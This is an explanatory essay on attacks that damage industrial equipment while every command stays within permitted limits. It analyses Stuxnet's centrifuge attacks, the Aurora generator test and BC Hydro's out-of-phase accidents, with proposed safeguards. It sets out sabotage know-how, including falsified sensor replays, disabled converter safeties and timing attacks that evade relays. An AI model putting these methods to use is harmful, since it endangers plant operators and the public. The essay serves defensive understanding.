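# Attacks that damage equipment while every command stays within its permitted limits

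## How can a permitted command damage a machine?

An industrial control system is the set of sensors, computers and powered devices that runs physical equipment, such as a pumping station, a chemical reactor, a generator or a hotel's cooling plant. Engineers build limits into these systems. A valve may open only so far, a motor may turn only so fast, and a shutdown system stops the machine if pressure or temperature gets too high. These limits usually prevent a single bad command from causing damage.

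Commands that stay within their permitted limits can still damage equipment. A motor that can safely handle one start may overheat after twenty in quick succession, even though the control system was right to accept each one. An attacker can therefore ruin the motor using only permitted commands. Deliberate damage of this kind is called a *within-envelope attack*.

### The control loop and its limits

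Automatic control relies on the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its 2023 guide to operational technology (computers that act on physical equipment). A sensor measures something, such as the pressure in a water pipe. A controller, usually a small industrial computer, compares the measurement with the *setpoint*, the value it has to hold, and calculates a correction, which it sends as a command to an *actuator*, a device such as a valve, breaker, pump or motor drive. The pressure changes, the sensor measures again, and the loop repeats, every few milliseconds in some plants and every few minutes in others.

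Real plants have many loops, and the reading from one sometimes determines the setpoint of another. Krotofil, Isakov and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Rocking the pocket book*, a white paper on attacks against chemical plants, that loops also affect each other through the process itself, which makes controllers hard to tune and can leave them unstable. A plant can therefore start to oscillate even without an attack.

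Two simple checks commonly stand between the controller and the actuator. A *static bound* is a fixed minimum and maximum for a command. A *rate limit* is a fixed cap on how fast the command may change. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, wrote both in one line for the chilled-water valves of hotel air conditioning. Let *a* be the valve opening that the controller asks for at step *t*, in percent, and *ā* the opening that the system actually sends:

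*ā*ₜ = clip( *ā*ₜ₋₁ + clip(*a*ₜ − *ā*ₜ₋₁, ±10), 0, 100 )

"Clip" means to cut a number back to the stated range. The inner clip applies the rate limit, ten percentage points per five-minute step, and the outer clip applies the static bound, from fully shut to fully open. If the controller commands 90 percent while the valve is at 40, the formula gives 50, then 60 at the next step, and so on up to 90.

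Separately from this traffic, the *protection system* reads the state of the machine and shuts it down when a measured value crosses a *trip limit*. In its fullest form, which NIST calls a safety instrumented system, it has its own sensors, logic and actuators and is often independent of normal control, so that a fault in the ordinary controller does not disable it. In *Consider the Consequences*, a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, Wyman (2017) noted that usually only hazardous processes, such as refineries and nuclear plants, have one. Elsewhere the protection may be an interlock, such as a rule that stops a pump when its inlet pressure falls too low. Engineers often program such rules into the same controller that runs the pump, and Wyman warned that this logic is sometimes the equipment's only protection.

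Together, these limits define the plant's *operating envelope*, the commands and measured values it allows. The envelope does stop crude attacks. Krotofil and colleagues remarked that someone who blindly tries to overheat a tank will probably only trigger an emergency shutdown and open some relief valves.

### Where a learned controller fits

Most controllers follow rules that an engineer wrote by hand. A *learned controller* is instead trained on data or in simulation, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward based on the results. It can replace the ordinary controller in the control loop. The hotel system of Ali and colleagues is designed to do this by choosing valve positions directly, but so far it runs on 104 units only in shadow mode, logging the positions it would have chosen without moving the valves.

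A learned controller can also sit one level higher and choose the setpoints. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane on two cooling plants, with energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent. One difficulty was keeping the plant within its constraints. Such a plant normally follows a written sequence of operations, which specifies both the setpoints and when to switch machines on and off (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). A learned controller that replaces this sequence also takes over the switching, and starts and stops strain machinery.

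Designers can limit a controller to a few preset choices. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a system in which the learned controller can turn each unit off or run it at one of two preset setpoints. This makes operation steadier but leaves the controller less room to optimise. Every option is within the permitted range, but restricting the options does not by itself limit how often the controller can switch between them.

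The safety layers around the hotel controller are fixed checks outside the learned part, with no parameters that training can alter. This is a sound design, but official advice is more cautious. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners in six other countries, urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because trouble can escalate before operators notice it. It also recommends a way to return to control without AI.

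### One moment and a whole history

The static bound in the formula above uses only the present command. The rate limit uses the present command and the previous one, and a simple trip limit uses only the latest measurement. None of the three accounts for how many times the machine has repeated an action, which largely determines wear.

Suppose a valve has exactly those two limits on its commands. In one year it stays at 40 percent. In another it moves back and forth between 40 and 50 percent, once every five minutes, for a total of about 105,000 moves. Every move is in range and none exceeds ten points, so both years pass the two checks, but the seals and the drive wear much more in the second. Ali and colleagues add a rule that makes a valve hold its position for three steps, which would reduce this valve's moves to about 35,000. The rule helps because it makes each decision depend partly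 on the recent past.

Joo and Kim (2026) report rare figures from real equipment in *Narrow and Deep*. They let AI agents built on large language models change setpoints on a working test plant that dries air for industrial rooms. Every command had to pass a layer of fixed checks. Some checks took earlier changes into account: they capped the change per hour and the cumulative change, and required a wait between changes. Over 14 runs the agents sent 61 commands and the layer rejected 25. Fifteen of those named a setpoint that was off limits for the run, one asked for too large a step, and nine exceeded the cumulative cap. The layer tests the permitted range before the cumulative cap, so a range check alone would have let all nine through. In the temperature runs, the range was 6 °C wide and the cumulative cap was 3 °C. Nobody was attacking the plant, and Joo and Kim do not present the cap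 as protection against wear. Still, the nine rejections show that a command within its permitted range can be unacceptable because of the changes that came before it.

Harm that depends on history takes several physical forms:

- **Oscillation and resonance:** small pushes that arrive at the frequency at which a machine naturally swings can build up into a large swing.
- **Repeated loading:** a part that easily survives one load can crack after many thousands of them, a process called fatigue.
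- **Pressure surge:** when a valve or pump quickly stops or starts a moving column of liquid, a wave of pressure runs along the pipe.
- **Slow drift:** a setpoint that creeps, or sits slightly wrong for months, lets heat or corrosion use up years of a machine's life early.

### A definition in four conditions

A within-envelope attack, in the strict sense, meets all of these conditions:

1. The plant's limits allow every command.
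2. The values that the plant monitors stay inside the trip limits.
3. The harm depends on the timing, order, repetition or duration of the commands.
4. Someone intends the harm.

An attack can also stay within limits in a looser sense, by crossing those of normal operation but not those that would mean immediate failure. Refineries use *integrity operating windows*, which the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice 584 (API, 2021) defines as limits on process variables, such as temperature or pressure, that can affect the equipment if operation strays beyond them for a predetermined period. *Implementing an 'Integrity Operating Window' Program* (Davis) describes the grades of limit. Equipment deteriorates rapidly beyond a *critical* limit, so operators must act at once. Exceeding a *standard* limit causes damage only if the excursion lasts, as when the skin of a heater tube runs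 too hot and the tube eventually fails. *Informational* limits mostly help engineers predict the plant's long-term condition.

Jerold Danis, a metallurgical engineer, gives an example of each of the first two in the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (2020). Acid in the overhead of a crude distillation tower corrodes it fast, so plants often put an alarm on the acid limit. Extra sulphur in the feed speeds up corrosion above 260 °C, but the damage is slow enough to leave time for a planned response. An attack that kept the sulphur high for a year would fit the looser sense.

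The difference matters a good deal for detection, because only the looser case involves a recorded limit that somebody crossed, and perhaps an alert that somebody ignored.

The same commands can therefore be within the envelope at one plant and outside it at another. In an invented example, a pump's motor windings warm by 8 degrees at each start, from the rush of current, and then cool by 1 degree a minute. With starts ten minutes apart, the windings cool completely before the next start. With starts five minutes apart, they keep 3 degrees each time and are 60 degrees hotter after twenty starts. If the controller enforces a ten-minute wait between starts, a guard that Wyman mentions for pumps, the rapid series is forbidden and the attack fails the first condition. If the plant has no such wait but does have a temperature trip on the windings, the trip may end the series before the insulation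 is damaged. A plant with neither protection would allow all twenty starts and record them as ordinary.

The usual limits on a command's size and speed of change do not rule out every harmful pattern of commands. An engineer can forbid a particular pattern after thinking of it and working out where the danger begins, so there is some truth in the objection that a within-envelope attack only shows that the envelope was badly drawn. But the objection assumes that someone has done this work for every machine and every combination of machines.

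### Overstress and broken limits

A decade earlier, the white paper by Krotofil and colleagues made a related distinction, sorting the effects of attacks on physical processes into three classes. *Equipment damage* is the breaking of machines or pipes. *Production damage* covers spoiled product, lost output and higher running or maintenance costs. *Compliance violation* means breaches of safety rules, pollution limits or contracts. According to the white paper, the classes overlap. For example, a valve that moves too rapidly can cause cavitation, the formation of vapour bubbles in the liquid, which wears the valve out. The paper classes this as production damage because of the maintenance it causes.

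Krotofil and colleagues distinguish two ways to damage equipment. One is to *overstress* it for a long time so that it wears out sooner, as when unstable control wears out a valve. The other is to *violate safety limits*. They put one version of Stuxnet, the malicious program that attacked uranium centrifuges in Iran, in each category. They classify the generator that Idaho National Laboratory researchers destroyed by remote command as a case of violated limits. They give each example about a sentence and don't analyze which commands the equipment would have accepted, so their classification is only a starting point.

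Overstress is close to the strict sense defined above but not identical to it, because overstress describes what happens to the metal and the four conditions mostly concern what happens at the limits. A furnace held somewhat above its normal range for months is overstressed, but the attack on it is within-envelope only in the looser sense. Conversely, a command that every check allows can still push a shaft past its strength, because the trip limit that engineers set for a machine is not the same as the load it can physically bear.

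### Trying the definition on cases

An intruder might order a pump to run at 130 percent of its maximum permitted speed. This attack may wreck the pump if nothing stops it, but it fails the first condition because the command exceeds the permitted limit. An attack also fails that condition if the intruder first raises the limit, because the one the engineers set is then no longer in force. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques, has separate entries for altering settings and for changing values repeatedly. For altered settings, *Modify Parameter* (2020) recommends looking for values outside the documented safe range or commands from an unapproved source. For repeated changes, *Brute Force I/O* (2020) lists equipment wear as a possible result and recommends monitoring the rate of commands. It compares that rate with the device's own scan cycle, so this method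 is much better suited to detecting fast repetition than a slow pattern that lasts for months.

If an intruder falsifies a pressure sensor so that it keeps showing 6 bar while the real pressure climbs past the 10-bar trip limit, the attack fails the second condition. That condition must apply to the true value of the monitored quantity, because otherwise any successful falsification would count as staying within limits. An attack that uses a false reading only to trigger permitted commands can still qualify. For example, if the false reading fluctuates slightly, the plant's own controller will respond with small, permitted corrections that wear the valve while the true pressure stays well below the trip limit.

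A single command can be enough to cause damage. A large ventilation fan may turn slowly backwards in a draught when its motor is off. "Start" is a permitted command and does no harm when the fan is at rest, but it puts a heavy twist on the shaft if the fan is turning backwards. Someone who waits for that moment to break the fan meets all four conditions with one command, provided that no interlock blocks the start and no monitored value reaches its trip level.

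An honest operator could also burn out the hypothetical pump's motor within a year by starting and stopping the pump all day because the tank it fills is too small. This differs from an attack only in intent. *BALLAST* (2026), a study of defences for industrial control systems, similarly treats gradual loss of pump efficiency as a maintenance condition, not an attack. Wyman quotes an operator who doubted that any attacker could do more damage than he and his colleagues had already done, and explains that layers of protection usually keep such mistakes from becoming serious. Wear may not trigger those layers. An honest operator and a saboteur can leave identical command logs and burnt windings, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as who sent the commands and why.

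## What did Stuxnet do to the centrifuges, and did it stay within limits?

The malicious program Stuxnet sabotaged the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, in Iran, from about 2007 until security researchers discovered it in 2010. It carried two attacks on the spinning rotors of the plant's gas centrifuges. The earlier attack raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, and the later one changed the rotors' speed. The fullest account of the physical side of the attacks is *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013). Ralph Langner, a control-system security specialist, analyzed the code and compared it with footage of the plant that Iran had broadcast. He concluded that the attackers wanted the rotors to fail early rather than to wreck the plant all at once.

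### A fragile machine in a forgiving plant

A gas centrifuge separates the lighter uranium atoms, which reactors and bombs need, from the heavier ones. Uranium hexafluoride, a gas, enters a tall tube spinning in a near vacuum. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, and the machine draws off an enriched stream and a depleted one. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pipe many together into a *cascade*. At Natanz, a cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, with fresh gas entering at the tenth.

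The Iranian model, the IR-1, came from a European design of around 1970 that the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had stolen and later sold on. Its design speed is 63,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). Iran could not make the rotors precisely enough. In a later account, Langner puts the life of the Pakistani version at about ten years, whereas the Iranian rotors kept cracking. Iran therefore ran them about 4,000 rpm below design speed. It probably lowered the gas pressure too, which would explain why the IR-1 managed at best half its theoretical output. Even so, breakage was high. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit the plant, spoke of failure rates of up to ten percent a year, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*

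Iran responded by building a plant that could keep operating when centrifuges failed. Each machine had a vibration sensor and three fast valves. When a rotor began to shake, the Cascade Protection System closed the valves to isolate that machine, and technicians replaced it while the others kept running. Isolating several machines in one stage raises the pressure in the rest, so each stage also had an exhaust valve. When the pressure passed a setpoint, a small pressure controller opened this valve and released the surplus gas into a dump system meant for emergencies.

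The arrangement worked, but it made a broken centrifuge unremarkable. The control-room screens showed each isolated machine as a grey dot, and two are visible in a press photograph of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008. Iran could build centrifuges faster than they crashed. Staff already expected many to break, so a few more broken by an attacker would not have seemed unusual.

### The pressure attack

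In November 2007 somebody submitted a sample of the first known version of Stuxnet to a public virus-scanning service, but the antivirus companies did not recognise it for years. This version targeted the controllers of the Cascade Protection System, each of which handled the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges.

*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, reconstructs the attack. The code waited about 30 days, until the plant was running steadily. It then recorded normal sensor readings and closed the valves on most of the centrifuges while fresh gas kept flowing in. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), it closed off 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade, leaving 54 open, including all 24 in the feed stage. In Langner's reading,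 the closed centrifuges included every one in the stages at both ends, so the gas had no way out. Pressure rose in the open centrifuges, and the extra gas pressed harder on the rotor walls. This went on for up to two hours, or until the pressure reached five times its normal value. The code then released the valves and went back to waiting.

Meanwhile, Stuxnet replayed 21 seconds of recorded readings in a loop, so the operators' screens showed a normal plant. Langner has since stressed that the replay mainly served to deceive the plant's control program, which was still running in the background and would have reacted to the true pressure. In *Fully Operational*, her testimony to a US congressional committee, Zetter (2025) describes 30 days of recording, but she seems to conflate the long wait with the short recording.

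The exhaust valves were a separate obstacle because each stage's pressure controller had its own sensor. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the code falsified the controllers' calibration so that they read any pressure as normal and never opened the valves. The controllers' displays in the cascade hall would then also have shown normal values.

Symantec and Langner disagree about what these valves were for. McDonald and colleagues at Symantec describe a group of "auxiliary valves" that control the flow into or out of each stage or the whole cascade. Langner argues that the first fifteen, one for each stage, relieved overpressure. The institute's analysis tends to support him, since it places most of the group on the dump line. If he is right, the attack had to defeat a protective device as well as block some pipes.

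At five times its normal pressure, uranium hexafluoride gas could turn solid. The institute estimated the normal pressure at the rotor wall at 20 to 30 torr (atmospheric pressure is 760), so five times that is 100 to 150 torr. It estimated that the gas solidifies at about 130 torr at 27 °C. The solid builds up unevenly on the wall and unbalances the rotor, which may then hit its casing.

On this analysis, one attack could destroy up to 30 centrifuges, about 18 percent of a cascade, if the feed stage survived, and all 54 of the open centrifuges if it did not. The isolated centrifuges could also be impaired afterwards, because the gas trapped inside them would keep circulating and heating up, but the institute called this case poorly understood because it does not arise in normal operation.

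### The speed attack

The version that appeared in 2009 targeted the drives instead of the valves. Each centrifuge has its own motor, and a programmable power supply called a *frequency converter* sets the motor's speed, which stays constant during normal production.

The attack ran in two parts, about a month apart. In the first, the code commanded the rotors to speed up from 63,000 to 84,600 rpm for fifteen minutes, including acceleration time, and then return to normal speed. The stress in the wall of a spinning tube grows with the square of its speed, so spinning a third faster raises the stress by about 80 percent. Albright and colleagues calculated that the rotor wall moves at 443 metres per second at 84,600 rpm. They estimated that the aluminium can withstand at most 440 to 450 metres per second.

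In the second part, the code commanded the rotors to slow to 120 rpm, almost a standstill, and speed up again within fifty minutes. The IR-1 normally runs above several *critical speeds*, at which the rotor vibrates strongly. The rotor has to pass through all of them whenever it starts or stops, so twice in a full run down and back up, and it can break on any pass.

The rotors may not have reached the commanded speeds. According to Albright and colleagues, the fifteen minutes probably ended before the machines reached full overspeed, though they may have gone fast enough to break anyway. The slowdown may have taken less than 200 hertz off the normal frequency of 1,064 hertz before it ended, in which case the rotors would have missed some or all of the critical speeds. Langner's later account assumes the rotors covered the full range. He argues that anyone in the hall without ear protection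 would have noticed, because the pitch would have risen noticeably during the overspeed and the machines would have fallen silent at 120 rpm, but this holds only if the rotors reached those speeds.

Hiding this attack took much less effort. Stuxnet suspended the ordinary control program, so the last speed readings stayed in the controller's memory and any connected display would have gone on showing them. Because the speed is supposed to be constant, an unchanging reading would have looked normal. Langner, who analysed the code, found that Stuxnet did not replay recorded data this time, although Zetter and many others write that it did.

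The speed attack also left the Cascade Protection System working. If a rotor cracked, the valves still closed around it and another dot turned grey. But Albright and colleagues report that each attack sequence switched off the frequency converters' own warnings and safety controls.

### Early failure or immediate destruction?

Langner argues that the attackers wanted slow damage, mostly because they passed up easy ways to destroy the centrifuges quickly. If they had let the pressure attack continue, the gas would have solidified and destroyed hundreds of centrifuges for each infected controller. Instead, the code closely monitored the pressure and the state of the machines, and stopped before that happened. In the speed attack, they could have held the overspeed until all the centrifuges broke. They also left the Cascade Protection System running during that attack, although they could have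 disabled it with a small piece of code they had already written for the earlier version.

Langner's suggested motive is also plausible. In the summer of 2010 Iran was operating about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, so destroying every running machine at once would have delayed it by no more than the two years that Langner attributes to Stuxnet. The engineers would also have known that something was wrong, whereas scattered failures left them doubting their own competence. Langner estimates that well over half the development cost went into concealment. Zetter also thinks the attacks were meant to cause gradual damage that staff could not easily trace, because they came in cycles and hit only some of the machines in each round.

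Other evidence, however, suggests that the attackers wanted to do more than wear the centrifuges down. They dropped the pressure attack, which both the institute and Symantec took as a sign that it had not broken enough centrifuges. The institute also described the second attack as destroying most of the machines in each cascade it hit. Ordering a rotor to spin to the limit of its strength would also be an odd choice for attackers who wanted only gentle wear.

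Even the pressure attack had less margin than Langner suggests. He says the gas solidifies at about 100 millibar (75 torr) at room temperature. A fivefold rise from the institute's estimate of wall pressure would go well past that. Either the code usually stopped earlier, perhaps because the vibration sensors gave a warning, or the attackers accepted that some rotors would crash during the attack. Langner's conclusion is convincing in ruling out an attempt to destroy the whole plant at once. It probably also holds for single rotors in the pressure attack, but it is much weaker for the overspeed run, because many of those rotors may have broken within the fifteen minutes.

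### How many centrifuges did Iran lose?

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues inferred this from the IAEA's quarterly reports and Iran's removal and replacement of roughly that many machines in late 2009 or early 2010. The damage was concentrated in one section of the plant, where Iran had disconnected 11 of 18 cascades by February 2010.

Losing 1,000 centrifuges in a few months was a lot, but Natanz also lost many in ordinary years. The plant had 8,692 installed at its peak. At a normal loss rate of ten percent a year, it would lose about 870 in a year, or a little over 200 in three months. The loss of 1,000 was well above that rate, but not far from what the plant might have lost in one bad year without any attack. At a plant that normally lost one percent a year, the same loss would have been very hard to explain as ordinary failures.

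Albright and colleagues considered causes other than Stuxnet, such as badly made parts in the affected section, but bad parts would not explain why the machines ran for so long before failing, or why an older section ran relatively well. They could not confirm that Natanz used either of the two makes of frequency converter the code looked for. Iran's statements do not settle much. Ahmadinejad admitted problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges, while the head of the atomic energy organisation said vigilance had prevented any harm.

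The evidence for the pressure attack is even weaker. The institute found that up to 20 percent of centrifuges crashed in the plant's first phase, close to the 18 percent that its own analysis allowed for, but incompetent operation could also have caused the crashes. Output per centrifuge also fell sharply in late 2008 and early 2009, and unusual amounts of uranium ended up in the dump tanks. The institute called its conclusion preliminary. Symantec left open whether the attack had worked, and Langner notes that no outsider knows how many controllers were infected.

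Analysts also disagree about whether Stuxnet set back Iran's nuclear programme. Output of enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges were disappearing. An analysis by Jones (2011), in *What Cyber Attack?*, is titled *Iran's Rate of Enriched Uranium Production Remains Steady*. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, judged the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" and thought Stuxnet might even have helped Iran. One of her reasons, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, is that it made the Iranians guard their plants more carefully. Albright's group, in an update that the newspaper Dawn reported in 2011, held that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion and used up scarce centrifuges but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium.

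These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Iran had spare centrifuges and was still installing more, so production could rise while rotors broke. Nobody can observe how fast it would have risen without Stuxnet, and Barzashka herself allows that growth might have been faster.

### Which limits did Stuxnet cross?

Each command in the pressure attack looks almost legitimate on its own. The Cascade Protection System routinely closed isolation valves, and no published account mentions a rule against closing 110 of them together. But in a strict within-envelope attack, the true readings also stay inside the trip limits, and here they did not. Langner notes that true readings from the points where gas enters and leaves the cascade would have shut the main feed valves and raised an alarm. The attack could continue only because the code kept those readings from the protection system.

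The overspeed run broke the limits more clearly. Stuxnet ordered the centrifuges to spin a third faster than their design speed, and that order was not permitted even though Stuxnet had first switched off the converters' safety controls.

The slowdown comes closest to an attack that strictly stays within permitted limits, but it still does not qualify. It never took the centrifuges above their normal speed, and every centrifuge passes through the same lower speeds when it is slowed for routine replacement. The harm came from repeatedly slowing running machines for no reason. However, production required a constant speed, the code had silenced the warnings that would have reported the change, and a rotor shaking badly enough to break would normally have exceeded the vibration limit as well.

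Stuxnet therefore stayed within limits only in the looser sense that it pushed the centrifuges out of normal operation without making them fail immediately. McDonald and colleagues similarly describe machinery forced "outside of their safe or normal performance envelope". The overspeed run barely fits even this looser sense, because the speed ordered was about the speed at which the rotor breaks apart. Like a strict within-envelope attack, Stuxnet did its damage gradually. The attackers limited each episode to minutes or hours and left weeks between episodes, so that the damage could build up among ordinary breakdowns.

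### Simple limits that could have stopped it

A pressure switch with its own sensor, wired directly to the feed valve, would probably have ended the pressure attack. Even a switch set at twice the normal pressure would have tripped long before the pressure reached five times normal. Natanz already had many pressure sensors, exhaust valves and alarms, but the infected controller could falsify all of their readings, so another sensor on the same controller would not have helped. A cap on the number of isolated centrifuges could also have worked. If separate logic had cut off the feed once, say, 40 of the 164 centrifuges were isolated, the pressure could not have kept rising. The drawback would have been more shutdowns at a plant designed to keep running through failures.

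Natanz never needed to run its centrifuges faster than 64,000 rpm. A fixed speed limit at that value, set in the converter so that nobody could change it over the network, would have blocked the overspeed command.

The slowdown is harder to prevent because the machines must be able to stop. A minimum speed would block ordinary maintenance. A trip that shut the centrifuges down when they ran too slowly would send them through the remaining critical speeds, which the safeguard should avoid. A rate limit could also make things worse, because a rotor that changes speed slowly spends longer at each critical speed. A better rule would depend on the state of the plant. While a cascade is enriching, the rule would block any order to slow all its centrifuges together and allow a run-down only for a machine that has been isolated or emptied of gas.

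Natanz may have had an independent safety system to protect its centrifuges. A rotor that slows down with gas inside can lose its balance and crash, so safety systems at such plants are designed to empty the centrifuges quickly when something goes wrong. Symantec told Albright and colleagues that it had found no code in Stuxnet to stop the centrifuges from being emptied. If an independent system did dump the gas during a slowdown, it may have saved some of the rotors, but it would have interrupted production.

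## What did the Aurora generator test show?

The Aurora test is the best-known demonstration that bad timing can make an ordinary command destructive. In March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing a circuit breaker, the heavy switch that connects a generator to the grid. Operators routinely give both commands, but closing the breaker while the generator was out of step with the grid caused the damage. Stuxnet, by contrast, had to order forbidden speeds and falsify readings to break centrifuges. Engineers still dispute whether the generator equipment's own limits would have allowed every command in the Aurora test.

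### In step and out of step

The voltage on the grid rises and falls in a regular wave, 60 times a second in North America. A generator makes a similar wave because its rotor is a magnet that spins past fixed windings. Before an operator connects the two, their waves should have the same height and frequency and peak at the same moment. The generator is then *synchronised* with the grid. Engineers express any gap between the peaks as an angle, from 0 degrees when the peaks coincide to 180 degrees when one wave peaks as the other reaches its lowest point.

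Once the breaker closes, magnetic forces hold the rotor in step with the grid. Little correction is needed if the waves already match. If they don't, the difference in voltage drives a large current through the windings, which forces the rotor sharply towards alignment. When the waves are 180 degrees apart, that difference is twice the normal voltage. The rotor and the engine or turbine that drives it are too heavy to change position instantly, so the shaft between them twists.

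In *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro*, Nagpal, Gu and colleagues (2022) calculated that connecting one large hydroelectric generator to the grid with a small mismatch, within what the design standards accept, twists the shaft about as hard as running at full power. From the voltages and currents recorded when the generator was connected 180 degrees out of phase, they calculated that the twist had reached about four times that level.

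A generator falls out of step after its breaker opens because the grid no longer keeps it at a matching speed. It speeds up if it was producing more power than the equipment still connected to it uses, and slows down if it was producing less. If production and use roughly balance, it may stay nearly in step for a long time, and closing the breaker then does no harm. The same "close" command can therefore be harmless or ruinous depending on the generator's state, as with the fan started while turning backwards.

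### The test

The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the test mainly to persuade people of the danger. Perry Pederson, who directed its control-system security programme, recalled in *Aurora revisited by its original project lead* (2014) that he needed a way to explain the danger to policymakers who had no technical training. He wrote that those who understood the physics "knew we were out to destroy a generator". Joseph Weiss, a control-system engineer who later worked on a Defense Department programme of countermeasures, adds in *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) that earlier hacking demonstrations had not changed industry executives' minds.

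Waltman writes in *Aurora*, an article for the public-records site MuckRock, that preparations took almost a year. The estimated cost was $2.8 million. Weiss dates the test to March 3, but Peterson (2014), a control-security specialist, quotes a departmental report from the following week that gives March 4 and uses an earlier code name, Pandora.

The machine was a diesel engine driving a generator that weighed 27 tons. Accounts disagree about its electrical rating. The team repeatedly opened a breaker between the generator and the grid and closed it when the two were out of step. In the video, as Zeller (2011) describes it in *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability*, the machine jolts visibly, small pieces fly out of the coupling between engine and generator, and after more than a dozen hits white smoke from the coupling fills the room. Instruments reportedly recorded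 twists of up to five times the normal level. Within about three minutes the machine could no longer generate power. Both the engine and the generator were damaged, and the engine was scrapped. Monitoring found no noticeable effect on the surrounding grid.

The public learned of the test that September, when CNN obtained the video. CNN's sources said the same method would work on the huge generators that supply the country, but the test covered only one machine, in one configuration and one scenario.

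### Why protection allows brief deviations

A protective relay measures voltage and current and signals a breaker to open when they indicate a fault. In *Myth or Reality* (2010), Zeller, an engineer at the relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, explains that relays don't react instantly because they filter their measurements. Averaging several readings, for example, prevents one bad reading from shutting down a generator.

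Suppose a relay averages its last ten readings and trips when the average passes 150. The normal reading is 100. A single false reading of 300 raises the average only to 120, so the generator keeps running. If the true value jumps to 300 and stays there, the average reaches 120, then 140, then 160, and the relay trips at the third reading. Averaging prevents the false alarm but delays a real trip by two readings. Engineers usually add a deliberate delay as well, so that the relay doesn't trip during brief grid disturbances that a healthy machine can withstand.

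One such disturbance occurred at the BC Hydro plant in 2018. Lightning caused a fault on a line 91 kilometres away, and for about a twentieth of a second the torque on one of the plant's generators was 2.3 times its rated level. A relay set to trip at the first sign of such a jolt would disconnect a healthy generator because of a distant fault, when the grid could least spare it. But the torque from an out-of-step closing is highest at the start, so a relay that waits long enough to rule out a distant fault may trip only after the peak torque has reached the shaft.

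It is better to intervene before the breaker closes. A *synchronism check* compares the voltages on the breaker's two sides and blocks it from closing if they don't match. Many generators have this check on their own breaker, but it doesn't help when a different breaker, further out in the network, separates the generator from the grid, because the voltages on both sides of the generator's own breaker still match.

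### Was the demonstration fair?

Zeller accepts that the damage was real but thinks CNN sensationalised the risk. He lists protection that the machine lacked: vibration switches, a limit on the diesel engine's speed, and a synchronism check on the breaker the team operated. He writes that the relay did have a synchronism check, but that the team disabled it as part of the simulated attack. He also objects that the demonstration treated the security barriers in front of the relay as trivial. Basler Electric, another relay maker, likewise describes Aurora as an attack that assumes an intruder can both defeat the synchronism check and operate the breaker.

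Weiss rejects this. Citing the person who designed and ran the test, he writes that the team did not add software, hack any relay or bypass any relay protection. He says they used the relay's own settings and closed the breaker at a bad moment, and the damage occurred before the existing protection could operate. The test plan also required participants to confirm beforehand that the set-up followed industry best practice.

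Zeller and Weiss may disagree partly over the meaning of words. Someone who turns off a function through a relay's ordinary settings has added no software, and might not count a synchronism check as "protection", since it prevents a closing and does not trip a machine. But if the check does count, the two men cannot both be right. A working check is meant to block these closings, so it must have been missing, switched off, set too loosely or too slow to detect the drift. Zeller's account is more specific, and Basler's description fits it. Both men have a stake in the answer. Zeller's employer sells relays whose existing functions he recommends, while Weiss helped to promote separate protective devices.

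Whether Aurora fits the definition of a within-envelope attack depends on whether the team switched off the check. If they did, they removed a limit that would have forbidden the closings, so the test fails the first condition, and Krotofil and colleagues were right to class it as a case of violated limits. If Weiss is right, the relay's limits allowed every command, and the test comes much closer to the strict sense. Current and torque left their normal ranges, but a trip limit with a time delay counts as crossed only when the deviation lasts longer than the delay.

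For the owner of a generator, the dispute matters less than it seems. Zeller himself writes that standard generator protection cannot stop a well-executed attack of this kind, and an intruder has no need to disable a synchronism check on a breaker that never had one. It remains uncertain how many generators depend on such a breaker and how hard it is to reach. A single test, whose organisers intended to break the machine, could not settle those questions. In a 2019 report that Weiss quotes, the security company Dragos called an Aurora-like result by direct manipulation of equipment "either extremely difficult, or outright impossible". It may be extremely difficult for an outsider, but the claim that it is impossible is hard to reconcile with the test or with what has happened by accident.

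### Two accidents at BC Hydro

A generator can be connected out of step without an attack. This happened twice in five days in December 2021 to a generator at a plant owned by BC Hydro, the public utility of British Columbia. The generator was rated at 526 megavolt-amperes, enough for a large city. Nagpal and colleagues traced both events to one wiring mistake.

The crew was finishing an upgrade that included a small voltage transformer, which supplies a measuring signal. The installer assumed that the terminals matched the wiring drawing, but they were reversed. This inverted the signal, so the instruments showed a perfect match when the generator and grid were 180 degrees apart. The automatic synchroniser, the dial that operators use for manual closing and the synchronism-check relay all took their signal from this transformer, so all three had the same error.

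A test under load should have revealed the error. The worker did not write down the relevant measurement, and somebody then based the official report on the previous unit's, which already contained perfect values.

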